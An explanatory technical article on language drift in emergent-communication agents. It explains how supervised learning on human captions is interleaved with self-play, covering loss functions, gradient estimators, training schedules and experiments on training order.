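# Interleaving supervised learning with self-play to keep communicating agents in natural language

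## Why do agents trained only on reward drift away from human language?

Language drift occurs when artificial agents' messages move away from human language during training on reward. It arises in agents built to use a language such as English for tasks with a partner, such as describing a picture so the partner can find it or negotiating a trade. Imitating human text teaches an agent what English looks like but little about how to use it for the task, and paying people to talk to a half-trained agent for tens of thousands of rounds is expensive. Researchers therefore commonly let two agents practise on each other and reward both whenever the task succeeds. Task scores rise, but the messages often stop being English.

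One remedy is to keep training on human examples while the agents practice for reward. In *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) used the name supervised self-play (S2P) for any training method that combines learning from human or expert data with practice for reward. Another remedy leaves a human-trained language model unchanged and uses reward only to choose among the sentences it produces. The case for either remedy is that reward alone constrains the agents' language rather little.

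### A round of the game

The agents are neural networks. A speaker observes something and sends a message, and a listener acts on the message. Much of the research uses a referential game, in which the speaker describes a target and the listener must pick it out from distractors. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) describes a version in which the computer picks two photographs each round, say of a cat and an apple, and makes the cat the target. The speaker sees both photographs, is told which is the target, and sends one symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The listener sees the photographs and the symbol but isn't told the target, and chooses a photograph. Both agents earn 1 if it chooses the cat and 0 otherwise. Later versions allow whole sentences and more distractors.

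A supervised update takes a human example, such as a picture with the caption "Jenny and Mike sit by a fire", and adjusts the speaker to make that caption more probable. A self-play update has the two agents play a round together and adjusts them to earn more reward. Only the supervised update carries any information about English. The seed data are the human examples that researchers use before self-play begins, and the target language is the language they want the agents to end up with.

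### Twenty-four codes, one of them English

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games long before anyone trained networks on them. In these games, signals have no meaning of their own, and the sender and receiver are both rewarded when the receiver's act fits what the sender saw. Skyrms (2008) points out in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* that if one code works perfectly, any permutation of its signals works just as well, so the meaning of a signal is "purely conventional".

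Suppose a speaker names one of four objects (a cat, a dog, an apple and a hammer) using one of the four English words for them, and a listener must pick the right object out of all four. A code assigns one word to each object, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible codes. The agents can earn full reward only if every object has its own word, which leaves 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 codes. One of these is English, but a code that swaps "cat" and "hammer" earns the same reward as long as the listener has learned the same swap.

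If people have labelled the cat and the dog, 16 codes fit those labels, because the apple and the hammer could each still get any of the four words. Only two of the 16 earn full reward: the English one and one that swaps "apple" and "hammer". With a third label, only the English code earns full reward, since only one word remains for the last object.

| Objects with a human label | Codes that agree with the labels | Of these, codes that earn full reward |
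|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 24 |
| 1 | 64 | 6 |
| 2 | 16 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |

Reward therefore saves the fourth label. The saving is much bigger in a larger game. Lowe and colleagues considered a million objects, each with six properties that can take ten values, and a language with one word for each of the 60 values. They calculated that someone who knows the language has this structure could work out all 60 words from 14 well-chosen examples, partly by the same kind of exclusion. That number is close to a lower bound for an ideal learner, and networks need more examples.

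The same paper loosely describes training as a search for a language with two known properties of the target language: it agrees with the human data, and agents can use it to earn a high reward. Interleaving is a way of enforcing both. On this view, self-play after supervised learning fills in the gaps that the labels left, but the four-word example shows a limit. With two objects unlabelled, self-play will push the agents to give them different words, but there is only an even chance that these will be the English ones.

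Counting codes shows which end points are acceptable, but not which ones training will reach. Agents can get stuck before reaching any of the 24. For example, the speaker may send the same signal whatever it sees while the listener ignores it, and Skyrms notes that neither can then do better by changing alone. Human data helps here too. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), discussing an earlier method by Lerer and Peysakhovich, explains that adding paired human data to self-play enlarges the set of initial conditions from which the agents reach the existing convention.

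When the listener has only two pictures to choose between, the agents do not even need a separate word for each object. In the photograph game of Lazaridou and colleagues, agents that started from nothing succeeded in 99 to 100 per cent of test rounds in every configuration, so one could not tell much about their vocabulary from their scores. In half of the configurations, the speaker used just two symbols for photographs of 463 kinds of things, and these corresponded roughly to living and non-living.

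### Why agents that start with English leave it

This explains why agents that start from nothing rarely arrive at English, but not why agents already taught English move away from it. If English earned full reward from the start, changing their language could not raise the agents' reward, though the reward would not correct accidental changes either. In practice the agents start out imperfect, and any change in word use that helps their particular listener raises the reward, whether or not the result is English. As Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) put it in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, the agents have no incentive to preserve the structure of their initial language.

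Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured this drift in a translation game. The speaker reads a French picture caption and writes an English message. The listener sees only that message and translates it into German. The speaker's reward is the log-probability that the listener assigns to the correct German sentence. Both agents had first learned to translate from human data, and the researchers used the human English captions only for measurement. They scored the English and the German with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation (higher is better). Joint training on reward raised the German score from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38.

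When Lee and colleagues ran a control that trained only the listener and left the speaker unchanged, German still reached 22.37. About three quarters of the gain therefore came with no change to the English. Training the speaker too added only about two points of German and lowered the English score by nearly fifteen. That proportion does not hold in every set-up. Lu and colleagues ran the same game but passed the learning signal to the speaker in a different way. Training the listener alone then gained 5.3 points of German, compared with 11.3 for joint training, which lowered the English score by 10.2. Keeping the speaker fixed can therefore sacrifice much of the improvement in German.

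In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, one drifted speaker described a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking on a table as "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by several more repetitions of "table". The listener still wrote the German for "an older man". Across the data, the speaker dropped many common English grammatical words, possibly because they do little to tell one caption from another. It also tended to run on, since it had no explicit incentive to end a message.

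Reward can even favour a private code over English. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained a speaker and a listener from scratch on reward alone, and the listener chose correctly 98 per cent of the time on difficult pairs of pictures. When the speaker instead used human captions, selected by a simple rule to share few words with the other picture's captions, a listener network trained on them reached only 73 per cent. People given such captions chose correctly in 87 per cent of rounds. A network with these limitations could interpret a private code more accurately than good English, and an agent that follows the reward will tend towards whatever messages its partner interprets most accurately.

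### Three ways to drift

The same 2020 paper describes three kinds of drift. Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar. Lu and colleagues give the example of "is it a cat?" becoming "is cat?", which a person can still understand.

In semantic drift, words stop matching what they literally describe, as in the cat-and-hammer swap from the four-word example. This happened in a real system when one of the speakers that Lee and colleagues trained began writing "punk" for "child". It did so in 15 of the 35 development examples whose English caption contained "child". The training data never linked the two words, so this was a new convention between the agents rather than a mistake.

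In pragmatic drift, the trained partner interprets a message differently than a person would. In experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues, one speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both pictures. The sentence was grammatical and true, but a person could only guess which picture the speaker meant. The listener that had trained with this speaker still picked the right one. Pragmatic drift can occur even when agents send only human-written sentences.

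### What the measures can miss

Task success, the share of rounds in which the listener acts correctly, does not reveal any of the three kinds of drift if the listener drifts too. The 98-per-cent speaker mentioned above scored 50 per cent with human listeners, which is chance when there are two pictures. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking* (2017) had already reported drift in agents that hold a conversation about objects in an image, and concluded that such work needs a measure of meaning besides task success.

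BLEU measures, here on a scale from 0 to 100, how many of the words and short word sequences in a machine's sentence also occur in a human reference. It gives low scores to accurate paraphrases. For example, "a pair of elephants and a large feline" is a fair rendering of "2 elephants and 1 lion" but shares almost no words with it. BLEU also falls as messages get longer, which is why Lee and colleagues capped the English message at the length of the French source. In Lu and colleagues' version, a similar cap reduced the drop in English BLEU from 10.2 points to 6.0. Part of that difference may come from the metric, and part from the cap limiting drift.

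Negative log-likelihood measures how improbable a message is according to a language model trained on human text, and perplexity expresses the same thing as an average per word. Lower scores mean more ordinary English, but neither metric measures whether the message fits what it is meant to describe. "Democracy is a political system" would score well as a description of two elephants and a lion. Lee and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they added language-model likelihood to the reward. The messages were slightly more probable than those of agents that also had to match a picture, but they were further from the correct English. To check meaning, researchers can test whether a separately trained network finds the right image from the message, though this test is only as reliable as that network.

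Success with human partners is the measure closest to what researchers want, but it costs money to collect, depends on how similar the distractors are, and can hide semantic drift because people are good at guessing. After Lazaridou and colleagues mixed human labels into their game in 2016, one speaker sent "dolphin" for a picture of a stretch of sea, and all ten people asked chose the sea. Across all the pairs tested, people found the target 68 per cent of the time. The gap between an agent's success with its own listener and its success with people is a rough but usable warning sign of pragmatic drift. It is rough because ungrammatical or wrong words also widen the gap.

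### What the experiments have to settle

Whether human data comes before or after self-play matters because networks learn one step at a time and can lose what they learned earlier. The order makes no difference when counting codes: two labels reduce the 24 codes to the same two that reward leaves from the 16. But in training, Lowe and colleagues found that self-play updates can undo part of what agents learned from human data, so they alternated the two kinds of update. The ratio of supervised to self-play updates also matters, or the weight of the supervised loss if training adds the two losses, as does whether the human data has to stay in use until the end. A schedule that does well on automatic measures must still produce messages that people understand.

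## How is training on human language interleaved with self-play?

Each training update changes the network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly an agent did on a batch of examples. The update computes the gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a short step the opposite way. To interleave human data with self-play, researchers need a loss for human messages, a loss for the game, and a rule for combining them.

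### The two losses

For the speaker, the supervised loss is the cross-entropy of a human caption. The speaker sees the picture and predicts the caption one word at a time, with the person's earlier words in front of it. The loss adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the speaker assigned to the words the person used:

L(supervised) = −Σ log p(word | picture, earlier words)

If the caption is "a red hat" and the speaker gives its three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the loss is −ln(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4), or about 3.2. The loss would be zero only if the speaker gave every word a probability of 1.

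The listener can learn from the same caption. In the picture game that Lowe and colleagues used, it converts the caption and each of ten pictures into lists of numbers, and scores each picture by the reciprocal of the squared distance between its list and the caption's. A softmax function turns the ten scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The listener's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the target, so a listener that gives all ten pictures equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3.

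The self-play loss is this same listener loss, except that the listener reads the speaker's message instead of the human caption. The game already determines which picture is the target, so nobody has to label it. Lazaridou and colleagues used a simpler self-play loss, the negative of the expected reward, in their 2016 photograph game.

### Passing a learning signal through words

Self-play poses no special difficulty for the listener, since a small change in its parameters changes its probabilities smoothly. The speaker is harder to train because it samples each word. A slightly higher probability for "cat" either leaves the sampled word unchanged or replaces it with a different one, so gradients from the listener's loss can't pass back through the message to the speaker's parameters.

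REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method, gets round this by treating the listener as a black box. The speaker samples a message, the agents finish the round, and the update changes the log-probability of that message in proportion to the reward:

gradient of expected reward = average of [reward × gradient of log p(message)]

A supervised update also uses the gradient of log p(message), but with a message that comes from a person. A REINFORCE update in effect trains the speaker to imitate itself, more strongly after rounds that went well. Researchers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as its recent average. If the agents have been winning 60 per cent of rounds, a win then counts as +0.4 and a loss as −0.6, so messages that failed become less probable.

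REINFORCE's gradient estimates are correct on average but vary widely. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) gave their agents 10,000 words and messages of up to 14 words, which allows about 10^56 different 14-word messages. In each round, the agents try one message and receive a single number as the reward, which doesn't show which word helped.

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, introduced an alternative that uses the inside of the listener. It starts from a different way of drawing a word. For every word in the vocabulary, the computer draws a random number from a fixed distribution (the Gumbel distribution), adds it to the logarithm of the word's probability, and sends the word with the highest total. Each word then turns up exactly as often as the speaker's probabilities prescribe. Only the last step,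 picking the highest total, has no useful derivative. When computing gradients, the estimator replaces that step with a softmax:

y(k) = exp((log p(k) + g(k)) / τ) / Σ exp((log p(j) + g(j)) / τ)

Here g(k) is the random number for word k, the sum runs over all words j, and the temperature τ controls how closely y resembles a single word. An example with three words and τ = 1:

| | cat | dog | apple |
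|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Its logarithm | −0.69 | −1.20 | −1.61 |
| Random number | 0.10 | 1.20 | −0.30 |
| Total | −0.59 | 0.00 | −1.91 |
| What the listener reads | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| What the gradient calculation uses | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.09 |

The listener reads only "dog". The gradient calculation treats the message as the mixture in the bottom row, so training can adjust the speaker according to whether a little more "cat" would have lowered the loss, even though the speaker never sent "cat". Using a real word in the forward pass and a mixture in the backward pass is called the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator. When Havrylov and Titov instead trained the agents on mixtures and then tested them with words, the agents' success rate fell by up to 20 per cent.

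The gradient is biased because it is computed for a message that the speaker did not send. According to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), a smaller τ reduces the bias but makes the gradient noisier. Havrylov and Titov checked how much harm the bias did in a game with 127 distractors. After the first 400 updates, the estimated direction was within 90 degrees of the true gradient more than 99 per cent of the time, which is enough to make progress. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates and ended with less effective messages. It did better only when messages were one word long, perhaps because there is less noise in that case.

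The choice of estimator also depends on the partner. The Gumbel estimator requires a differentiable listener and a differentiable loss. REINFORCE needs only a score, so it works with a human partner or with a reward for closing a deal. *EGG* (2019), a software toolkit for building such games, offers both estimators and a hybrid that trains the listener by ordinary backpropagation and the speaker by REINFORCE. Lowe and colleagues used the straight-through estimator with τ = 1, as did Lu and colleagues for most of their agents.

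### The schedules

Lowe and colleagues described six schedules. In each, they split the human data into training and validation sets and used the validation set to decide when to stop.

Two of the schedules use human data in a single phase. In self-play then supervised learning (`sp2sup` in the paper), the agents invent a code and practise until their task performance stops improving, then train on human data until the listener's performance on the validation part levels off. Supervised learning then self-play (`sup2sp`) reverses the phases. Neither schedule interleaves the two kinds of training, so they serve as end points for comparison with schedules that do.

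The random schedule (`rand`) mixes supervised and self-play updates from the start, with no separate pretraining phase. Before each update, it chooses supervised learning with probability q and self-play otherwise.

The block schedule (`sched`) first trains both agents on human data until validation performance levels off. It then alternates between l self-play updates and m supervised updates. The agents can drift from natural language during the l self-play updates before training on human data corrects them.

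Two variants limit that drift by freezing the speaker, which leaves its parameters unchanged while the listener keeps learning. In the first (`sched_frz`), the speaker stays frozen from the end of pretraining, and the listener has to adapt to the speaker's errors. Lowe and colleagues found that these agents did poorly in self-play, so they added a variant (`sched_rand_frz`) that freezes the speaker with probability r during both supervised and self-play updates. They don't specify how often to make the random choice, but the natural reading is once per round. Freezing the speaker was less of a drawback in their experiments than it might be elsewhere, because their goal was a listener that performs well with an English-speaking partner.

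On that reading, one piece of pseudocode covers all three block schedules. Setting r = 0 gives the plain version, and setting r = 1 gives the version with a permanently frozen speaker.

```
pretrain speaker and listener on human data
repeat until validation performance levels off:
    frozen = true with probability r, else false

    repeat l times:                        # self-play
        draw a target and distractors
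        message = speaker(target)
        loss = listener_loss(message, target, distractors)
        update listener to lower loss
        if not frozen: update speaker to lower loss

    repeat m times:                        # supervised
        draw a target with its human caption, and distractors
        update listener to lower
            listener_loss(caption, target, distractors)
        if not frozen: update speaker to lower
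            speaker_loss(caption, target)
```

The paper lists these values among the settings that the researchers considered:

| Setting | What it controls | Values |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance of a supervised update in the random schedule | 0.75 |
| l | Self-play updates per round | 0, 30, 40, 50 |
| m | Supervised updates per round | 0, 1, 30, 40, 50, 70 |
| r | Chance that the speaker is frozen | 0.5 |
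| Pretraining | Supervised updates before the first round | 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 |
| Optimiser | How a gradient becomes a step | Adam, stochastic gradient descent |

The block schedule alternates l batches of self-play with m batches of supervised learning on human data. With l = 50 and m = 1, the agents see one batch of human data for every fifty batches of self-play. With m = 0, the schedule reduces to supervised learning followed by self-play, and with l = 0, there is no self-play.

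All six schedules are fixed in advance. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) proposed one that adapts during training in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*. They trained large language models by alternating between imitating written answers and learning from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Their rule measures how far each loss is above the lowest value it reaches when trained alone, multiplies each gap by a chosen weight, and trains on the loss with the larger weighted gap. Under this rule, a speaker would return to training on captions whenever captioning had the larger weighted gap. The rule requires regular evaluation of both losses and extra runs to find their lowest values.

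### Adding the losses

Instead of taking turns, training can lower both losses in every update:

L = L(self-play) + α L(supervised)

The supervised weight α sets how strongly human data counts. Lu and colleagues used this form as their version of S2P in a simple naming game, with α = 1 by default. A later paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), described it as replaying the pretraining data during interaction. Some papers weight the self-play loss instead. For example, Havrylov and Titov minimised L(caption) + λ L(game), so their λ corresponds to 1/α, apart from a change in the overall step size.

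Even when α, the weight on the caption loss, is 1, the two losses can influence training unequally. The caption loss is a sum over words. Averaging over the words instead would divide the gradient from a 15-word caption by 15, which has the same effect as dividing α by 15. Values of α from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers define the losses in the same way.

Adding the losses also takes more computation per update, since each update needs a batch of human data and a batch from the game. For a language model with about a billion parameters, Fernando and colleagues found that adding their two losses raised running time by over 50 per cent compared with training on one loss after the other. Alternating between the losses added almost no running time and gave similar results.

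### From a coin toss to a weight

The random schedule and the weighted sum look like different methods, but on average they make the same update. Write g(sup) and g(self) for the gradients of the supervised and self-play losses, and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of a step. A random step changes the parameters by −η g(sup) with probability q and by −η g(self) with probability 1 − q. The average change is

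−η [q g(sup) + (1 − q) g(self)]

Taking out the factor 1 − q gives

−η (1 − q) [g(self) + (q / (1 − q)) g(sup)]

The expression in square brackets is the gradient of L(self-play) + α L(supervised), with

α = q / (1 − q)

The setting q = 0.75 therefore gives α = 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, with a learning rate a quarter of the original. In the 2016 experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, the speaker switched with equal probability between playing the game and naming objects in photographs, which gives the speaker α = 1. The listener never trained on the labels, so its α was 0.

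A weight of α corresponds to a fraction q = α / (1 + α) of updates being supervised. For example, a weight of 0.5 corresponds to one supervised update in every three.

In a block schedule, supervised updates make up m / (l + m) of the total. Substituting this for q gives α ≈ m / l. With l = 50 and m = 30, for example, α is about 0.6. The largest ratio in the settings above, excluding l = 0, is 70 / 30, or about 2.3. The random schedule at q = 0.75 has a ratio of about 3, so it gave human data more weight than any block schedule that included self-play. Any difference in their performance could therefore come from the ratio rather than the pattern of updates.

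Freezing the speaker at random does not change its ratio of supervised to self-play updates, because it misses both kinds at the same rate. At r = 0.5, it learns about half as fast relative to the listener.

### When the equivalence fails

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, in which the step is the gradient times the learning rate, and the same learning rate for supervised and self-play updates. If the supervised rate is twice as large, α doubles. The derivation also describes only one step from one set of parameters. Over many steps it holds only approximately, and only if the steps are small enough that g(sup) and g(self) hardly change between one kind of update and the next.

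Fernando and colleagues proved a stronger result for their own two losses. When training alternates randomly between them with a suitably small step size, their weighted sum approaches its lowest possible value. The proof covers a model whose scores are a linear function of fixed features. It doesn't apply to speakers and listeners, because they are deeper networks and, in self-play, also generate the messages they learn from.

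Long blocks strain the small-steps assumption most. Take a single parameter x, and suppose that self-play pulls it towards 0 and human data towards 1, with losses x²/2 and (x − 1)²/2. The weighted sum with α = 3 has its minimum at x = 0.75. Now alternate with a learning rate of 0.1, keeping three supervised updates for each self-play update:

| Block lengths | Learning rate | x after self-play | x after supervised updates |
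|---|---|---|---|
| l = 1, m = 3 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| l = 10, m = 30 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| l = 10, m = 30 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

Short blocks keep x near 0.75. Blocks ten times as long make it swing most of the way from one goal to the other, so the result depends on where in the round training stops. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth cancels the effect of the longer blocks, because x then moves about as far within each block as it did before. Lowe and colleagues saw a similar zig-zag, in which validation performance usually fell after each self-play block and recovered after the supervised one. Fernando and colleagues also saw large swings when their adaptive rule compared the two losses only once every 1,000 steps.

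The example assumes that the two goals conflict. If one setting of the parameters minimised both losses, as English does in the four-word game, it would also minimise their weighted sum for any positive α. The ratio would then affect the path and speed of training more than the end result. In practice, the agents' limitations often make the goals conflict, and α sets the trade-off between them.

Even when the steps are small, the methods differ in noise. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, compared two ways of giving a rare group of examples more influence: drawing it more often, or multiplying its loss. Both give the same expected gradient. In one of their simulations, the group that favoured the better solution should have had 60 per cent of the influence but supplied only 10 per cent of the data. Multiplying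 its loss by six made the steps so uneven that training left the better solution and settled at a worse one, whereas drawing the group 60 per cent of the time kept training at the better one. A schedule that does one supervised update in ten would need to multiply the supervised loss by 27 to reach α = 3, and would run the same risk. The weighted sum avoids noise from the choice of update because it uses both gradients every time.

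Adaptive optimisers such as Adam also affect the balance between the supervised and self-play losses. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients and divides it by a measure of their recent size. With its usual settings, the average covers roughly the last ten updates. If both losses share one copy of Adam, the first few supervised updates in a block therefore still carry some momentum from self-play, and the ratio between the loss weights is roughly preserved when the losses alternate often. If each loss has its own copy, multiplying the supervised loss by 3 has almost no effect because Adam divides the 3 out, so the balance depends on the number of updates each loss gets.

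Gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a set limit, can distort the ratio further. Suppose the supervised gradient has length 10, the self-play gradient has length 1, and the limit is 1. Under alternation, clipping cuts the supervised gradient to a tenth of its length and leaves the self-play gradient unchanged, as though α had fallen from 3 to 0.3. Under the weighted sum, clipping shortens the combined gradient without changing its direction, so α stays at 3. For a run with Adam or clipping, q = 0.75 therefore measures how often the agents saw human data, but α = 3 is only a rough guide to how much that data influenced them.

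### Replaying human data and penalising change

A KL penalty uses different information from the supervised loss. It compares the speaker's word probabilities with those of a reference model, on messages that the speaker itself produces, and needs no human examples during self-play. Havrylov and Titov used a reference model that had learned from captions without seeing the pictures. They pointed out that such a penalty makes messages statistically similar to English but lets "red" come to mean blue, so they turned to a caption loss. A frozen copy of the pretrained speaker does see the picture, so using it as the reference would discourage that swap. It would also discourage the speaker from unlearning any mistakes it made in pretraining, which human captions could correct. In their work on language models, Fernando and colleagues also object that the penalty acts only on inputs from the new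 stage of training, so the model can still forget what it learned on inputs from earlier stages.

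## Should supervised learning come before self-play?

In the two games that Lowe and colleagues tried, agents learned the target language best when they received all the available examples of it before self-play began. Much of the earlier research let agents invent a language first, leaving its translation into a natural language for later. Lowe and colleagues compared the two orders directly, but they measured only how well the listener understood the target language by the end.

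### An object game and a picture game

In the object game, the speaker sees one of the million objects described earlier, each with six properties (such as shape and colour) that can each take ten values. It sends six words from the 60-word language, and the listener has to predict all six values. The target language is artificial and puts the properties in an arbitrary order, so a shaded blue triangle might be "blue, triangle, shaded". Both agents are small networks with two linear layers. The score is the number of target-language examples the listener needs to reach 95 per cent accuracy on new objects, so lower is better.

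Lowe and colleagues calculated that a person who knows the structure of the language needs at least 14 examples. Nine objects with no values in common sort the 60 words into ten groups of six, with the tenth group known by exclusion. The person then knows which six words go with which six values, but not how they pair up within a group. Further objects that mix values from different groups reveal the pairs, because a word that occurs in both an old message and a new one must name the value the two objects share. The paper allows five of these objects, for a total of 14.

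That seems too few, because there are 50 pairings to find, five in each of ten groups, and five objects contain only 30 values. Nine more objects would be enough, for a total of 18. But each language keeps its properties in a fixed order, and a person who used that fact could manage with fewer than 14. The number is a rough guide, but the comparison between training orders doesn't depend on it.

The picture game uses English. The speaker describes a photograph, and the listener must find it among nine randomly chosen distractors. The captions come from MS COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of photographs that people have described. The researchers set the vocabulary at 100 words and the maximum length at 15, and dropped captions with more than 30 per cent of their words outside the vocabulary. Here the score is the listener's accuracy on new pictures after training with 10,000 examples in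 total, so higher is better.

### Holding examples back

Lowe and colleagues compared orders by varying how many examples the agents received at the start and holding back the rest for supervised learning at the end. At one extreme, the agents invented a code without any examples and then trained on all of them. At the other, they received every example at the start as seed data. In between, the agents used the random and block schedules on some of the examples and finished with supervised learning on the rest.

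In both games, putting every example in the seed worked best. In the object game, agents trained this way needed far fewer examples. With fewer than 17 examples in the seed, adding self-play was no better than supervised learning alone. In the picture game, accuracy was highest when all 10,000 examples were in the seed. Continuing to use human data after self-play started still helped in the picture game, where agents that kept alternating between supervised learning and self-play did much better than those that ended with uninterrupted self-play.

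### Hard to find, or too different to help?

Lowe and colleagues give three reasons for the result. One is that agents starting from nothing can get stuck before they find a useful code, whereas examples of the target language give them a code to start from.

This problem occurs in many environments, particularly where reward is rare, but it can't be the whole explanation. In a smaller version of the object game, agents consistently found a working code from scratch, yet they still ended up with a worse language when supervised learning came after self-play than when it came first.

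The researchers also argue that invented codes are too unlike the target language to be useful. They point to the 17 examples that the object game needed before self-play began to help, and speculate that invented and human languages develop under different pressures. For the picture game, they trained two populations of 50 agents, one with 1,000 initial examples and the other with 10,000. They then distilled each population into a single student, a network trained to reproduce the agents' answers. Both students did well with unfamiliar agents from their own population, but the 10,000-example student did significantly better with an expert that spoke the target language.

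The comparison between students shows that more human data brings the agents' language closer to English. It is weak evidence about whether supervised learning should come before self-play, because ten times as much data should help in either order.

### Ten words, four of them labelled

The strongest evidence supports the remaining explanation, that agents have to unlearn a code they invented first. The smaller object game has one property with ten values, and ten words to name them. The agents received examples of the target language for only four words.

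Suppose the values are colours and the examples cover red, blue, green and black. The table shows how a listener might interpret each word, assuming that supervised updates change only the labelled words. The codes are made up, but Lowe and colleagues found the same pattern.

| Word | After self-play alone | Self-play, then supervised | Supervised, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| red (labelled) | pink | red | red |
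| blue (labelled) | green | blue | blue |
| green (labelled) | grey | green | green |
| black (labelled) | red | black | black |
| white | blue | blue | grey |
| pink | purple | purple | pink |
| grey | black | black | brown |
| brown | white | white | orange |
| orange | brown | brown | purple |
| purple | orange | orange | white |

The code from self-play alone works perfectly because each word refers to a different colour. Supervised learning then corrects the four labelled words and leaves the others unchanged. "White" still means blue and "grey" still means black, so blue and black now have two words each, and the listener has no word for pink or grey.

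The speaker has the matching fault. In the invented code it called pink "red", and none of the examples mention pink, so it now uses "red" for both red and pink. It also uses "green" for both green and grey. When the target is pink, the listener receives "red" and gives the wrong answer. The supervised loss can't correct this, because the speaker already gets every labelled example right.

In the opposite order, the agents start self-play with four correct words. The reward then favours giving the other six colours a word each. In the example, most of these words are wrong, but the code works and agrees with all the labels. Agents with the faulty code could also repair it by playing more rounds, but that would be self-play after supervised learning.

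If the invented code is random, an average of 2.4 of the six unlabelled words should clash with a labelled one, so the agents should fail on about a quarter of the colours. Only one code in 210 would avoid a clash altogether. The order should matter less for how well the listener understands the target language. With supervised learning first, self-play gets one of the six remaining words right on average, by luck, compared with 0.6 when self-play comes first, so the listener understands about 5 words out of 10 rather than 4.6.

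The gap grows as more words are labelled. With nine of the ten words labelled, self-play supplies the tenth by exclusion, while an invented code has the tenth word right only one time in ten. Exclusion is also more useful in the full object game, where every message has six words, so each example narrows down six meanings at once.

### Fifty well-formed languages

The trouble may be only that agents invent bad languages. To test this, Lowe and colleagues used a program to generate languages instead. These had exactly the structure of the target language, including one word for each value, but with the words and the order of the properties shuffled. They distilled 50 of these languages into one student, trained it on examples of the target language, and compared it with a student distilled from 50 agents that had learned from examples first and practised afterwards.

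The student that began with the well-formed languages still needed three times as many examples to reach 95 per cent accuracy. The test favoured starting with self-play, because self-play rarely produces languages so close in structure to the target.

Distillation is probably part of the reason. A word that means "red" in one language means "triangle" in another, so a student that copies all 50 listeners learns to roughly average their answers, which is not much better than guessing. It doesn't learn what would be useful, that every value has exactly one word. Lowe and colleagues suggest Bayesian methods, which would infer the shared rules from the invented languages and then use the examples to narrow down the possible target languages. Their result is therefore evidence against inventing a language first and then fine-tuning in the usual way, but a better learning method might change the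 result.

### Only the listener took the test

Lowe and colleagues compared the two orders only by how well the listener understood the target language. They note that the same approach could train a speaker, but leave that to future work. Nobody tested whether people could understand what the trained speaker wrote.

A good listener score doesn't show that the speaker still uses natural English. The listener trains on both human captions and the speaker's messages, so it could understand both English and a speaker whose English had drifted. Someone who wants an agent to talk to people needs evidence about the speaker, which the experiments on training order don't provide.

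The English was also limited to a vocabulary of 100 words, which can't express much about a photograph, and distractors chosen at random are often easy to tell apart. The agents had no earlier training on large amounts of text, and each game lasted a single round. Yet Lowe and colleagues conclude in their abstract that "it is not beneficial to emerge languages from scratch", a broader claim than two small games can establish.

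### When an invented language comes first and helps

Self-play before supervised learning did badly in these games, but it has worked for other researchers. In *Emergent Communication Pretraining for Few-Shot Machine Translation*, Li, Ponti and colleagues (2020) trained agents to play a picture game on 50,000 photographs without captions. They then built a translation network from a listener, which became the half that reads the source sentence, and a speaker, which became the half that writes the translation. They put a small adapter network between the two and added a penalty, which faded during training, for moving the parameters away from their starting values. After fine-tuning on only 500 English–German sentence pairs, the network had a BLEU score of 8.44, compared with 4.28 for an ordinary network that started from random parameters.

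Some of that gain came from the additions. The adapter alone raised the score to 5.21, and pretraining plus the adapter raised it to 7.52, so pretraining added about 2.3 points. With the penalty but no adapter, the pretrained network scored at most 4.17, slightly below the network with no pretraining.

Li and colleagues address a different question from Lowe and colleagues, although they describe their own work as going in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues' translation experiment compares pretraining on an invented language with no pretraining. Lowe and colleagues' experiments give agents the same examples of the target language and vary when they receive them. Pretraining on an invented language can be better than starting from random parameters and still be worse than starting with human data.

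The difference in baselines doesn't explain the whole conflict. Inventing a code first was no better than supervised learning alone in the object game, but it was clearly better in translation. The reason may be what each method carries over from the invented code. In the translation experiment, the invented vocabulary had no connection to the words of either human language, and when Li and colleagues froze the pretrained halves and trained only the adapter, the BLEU score was zero. The benefit must have come from something more general than word meanings, perhaps a better starting point for reading and writing sequences. The object game has simple networks and six-word messages, so there is less of this general skill to transfer, and the wrong word meanings still interfere.

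Research that transfers only the text of an invented language supports this reading. In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) had a trained speaker describe millions of photographs in its own code. They trained a new language model on these messages and then on 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of a human language. This lowered perplexity by an average of 24.6 per cent across ten human languages, compared with training on the human text alone.

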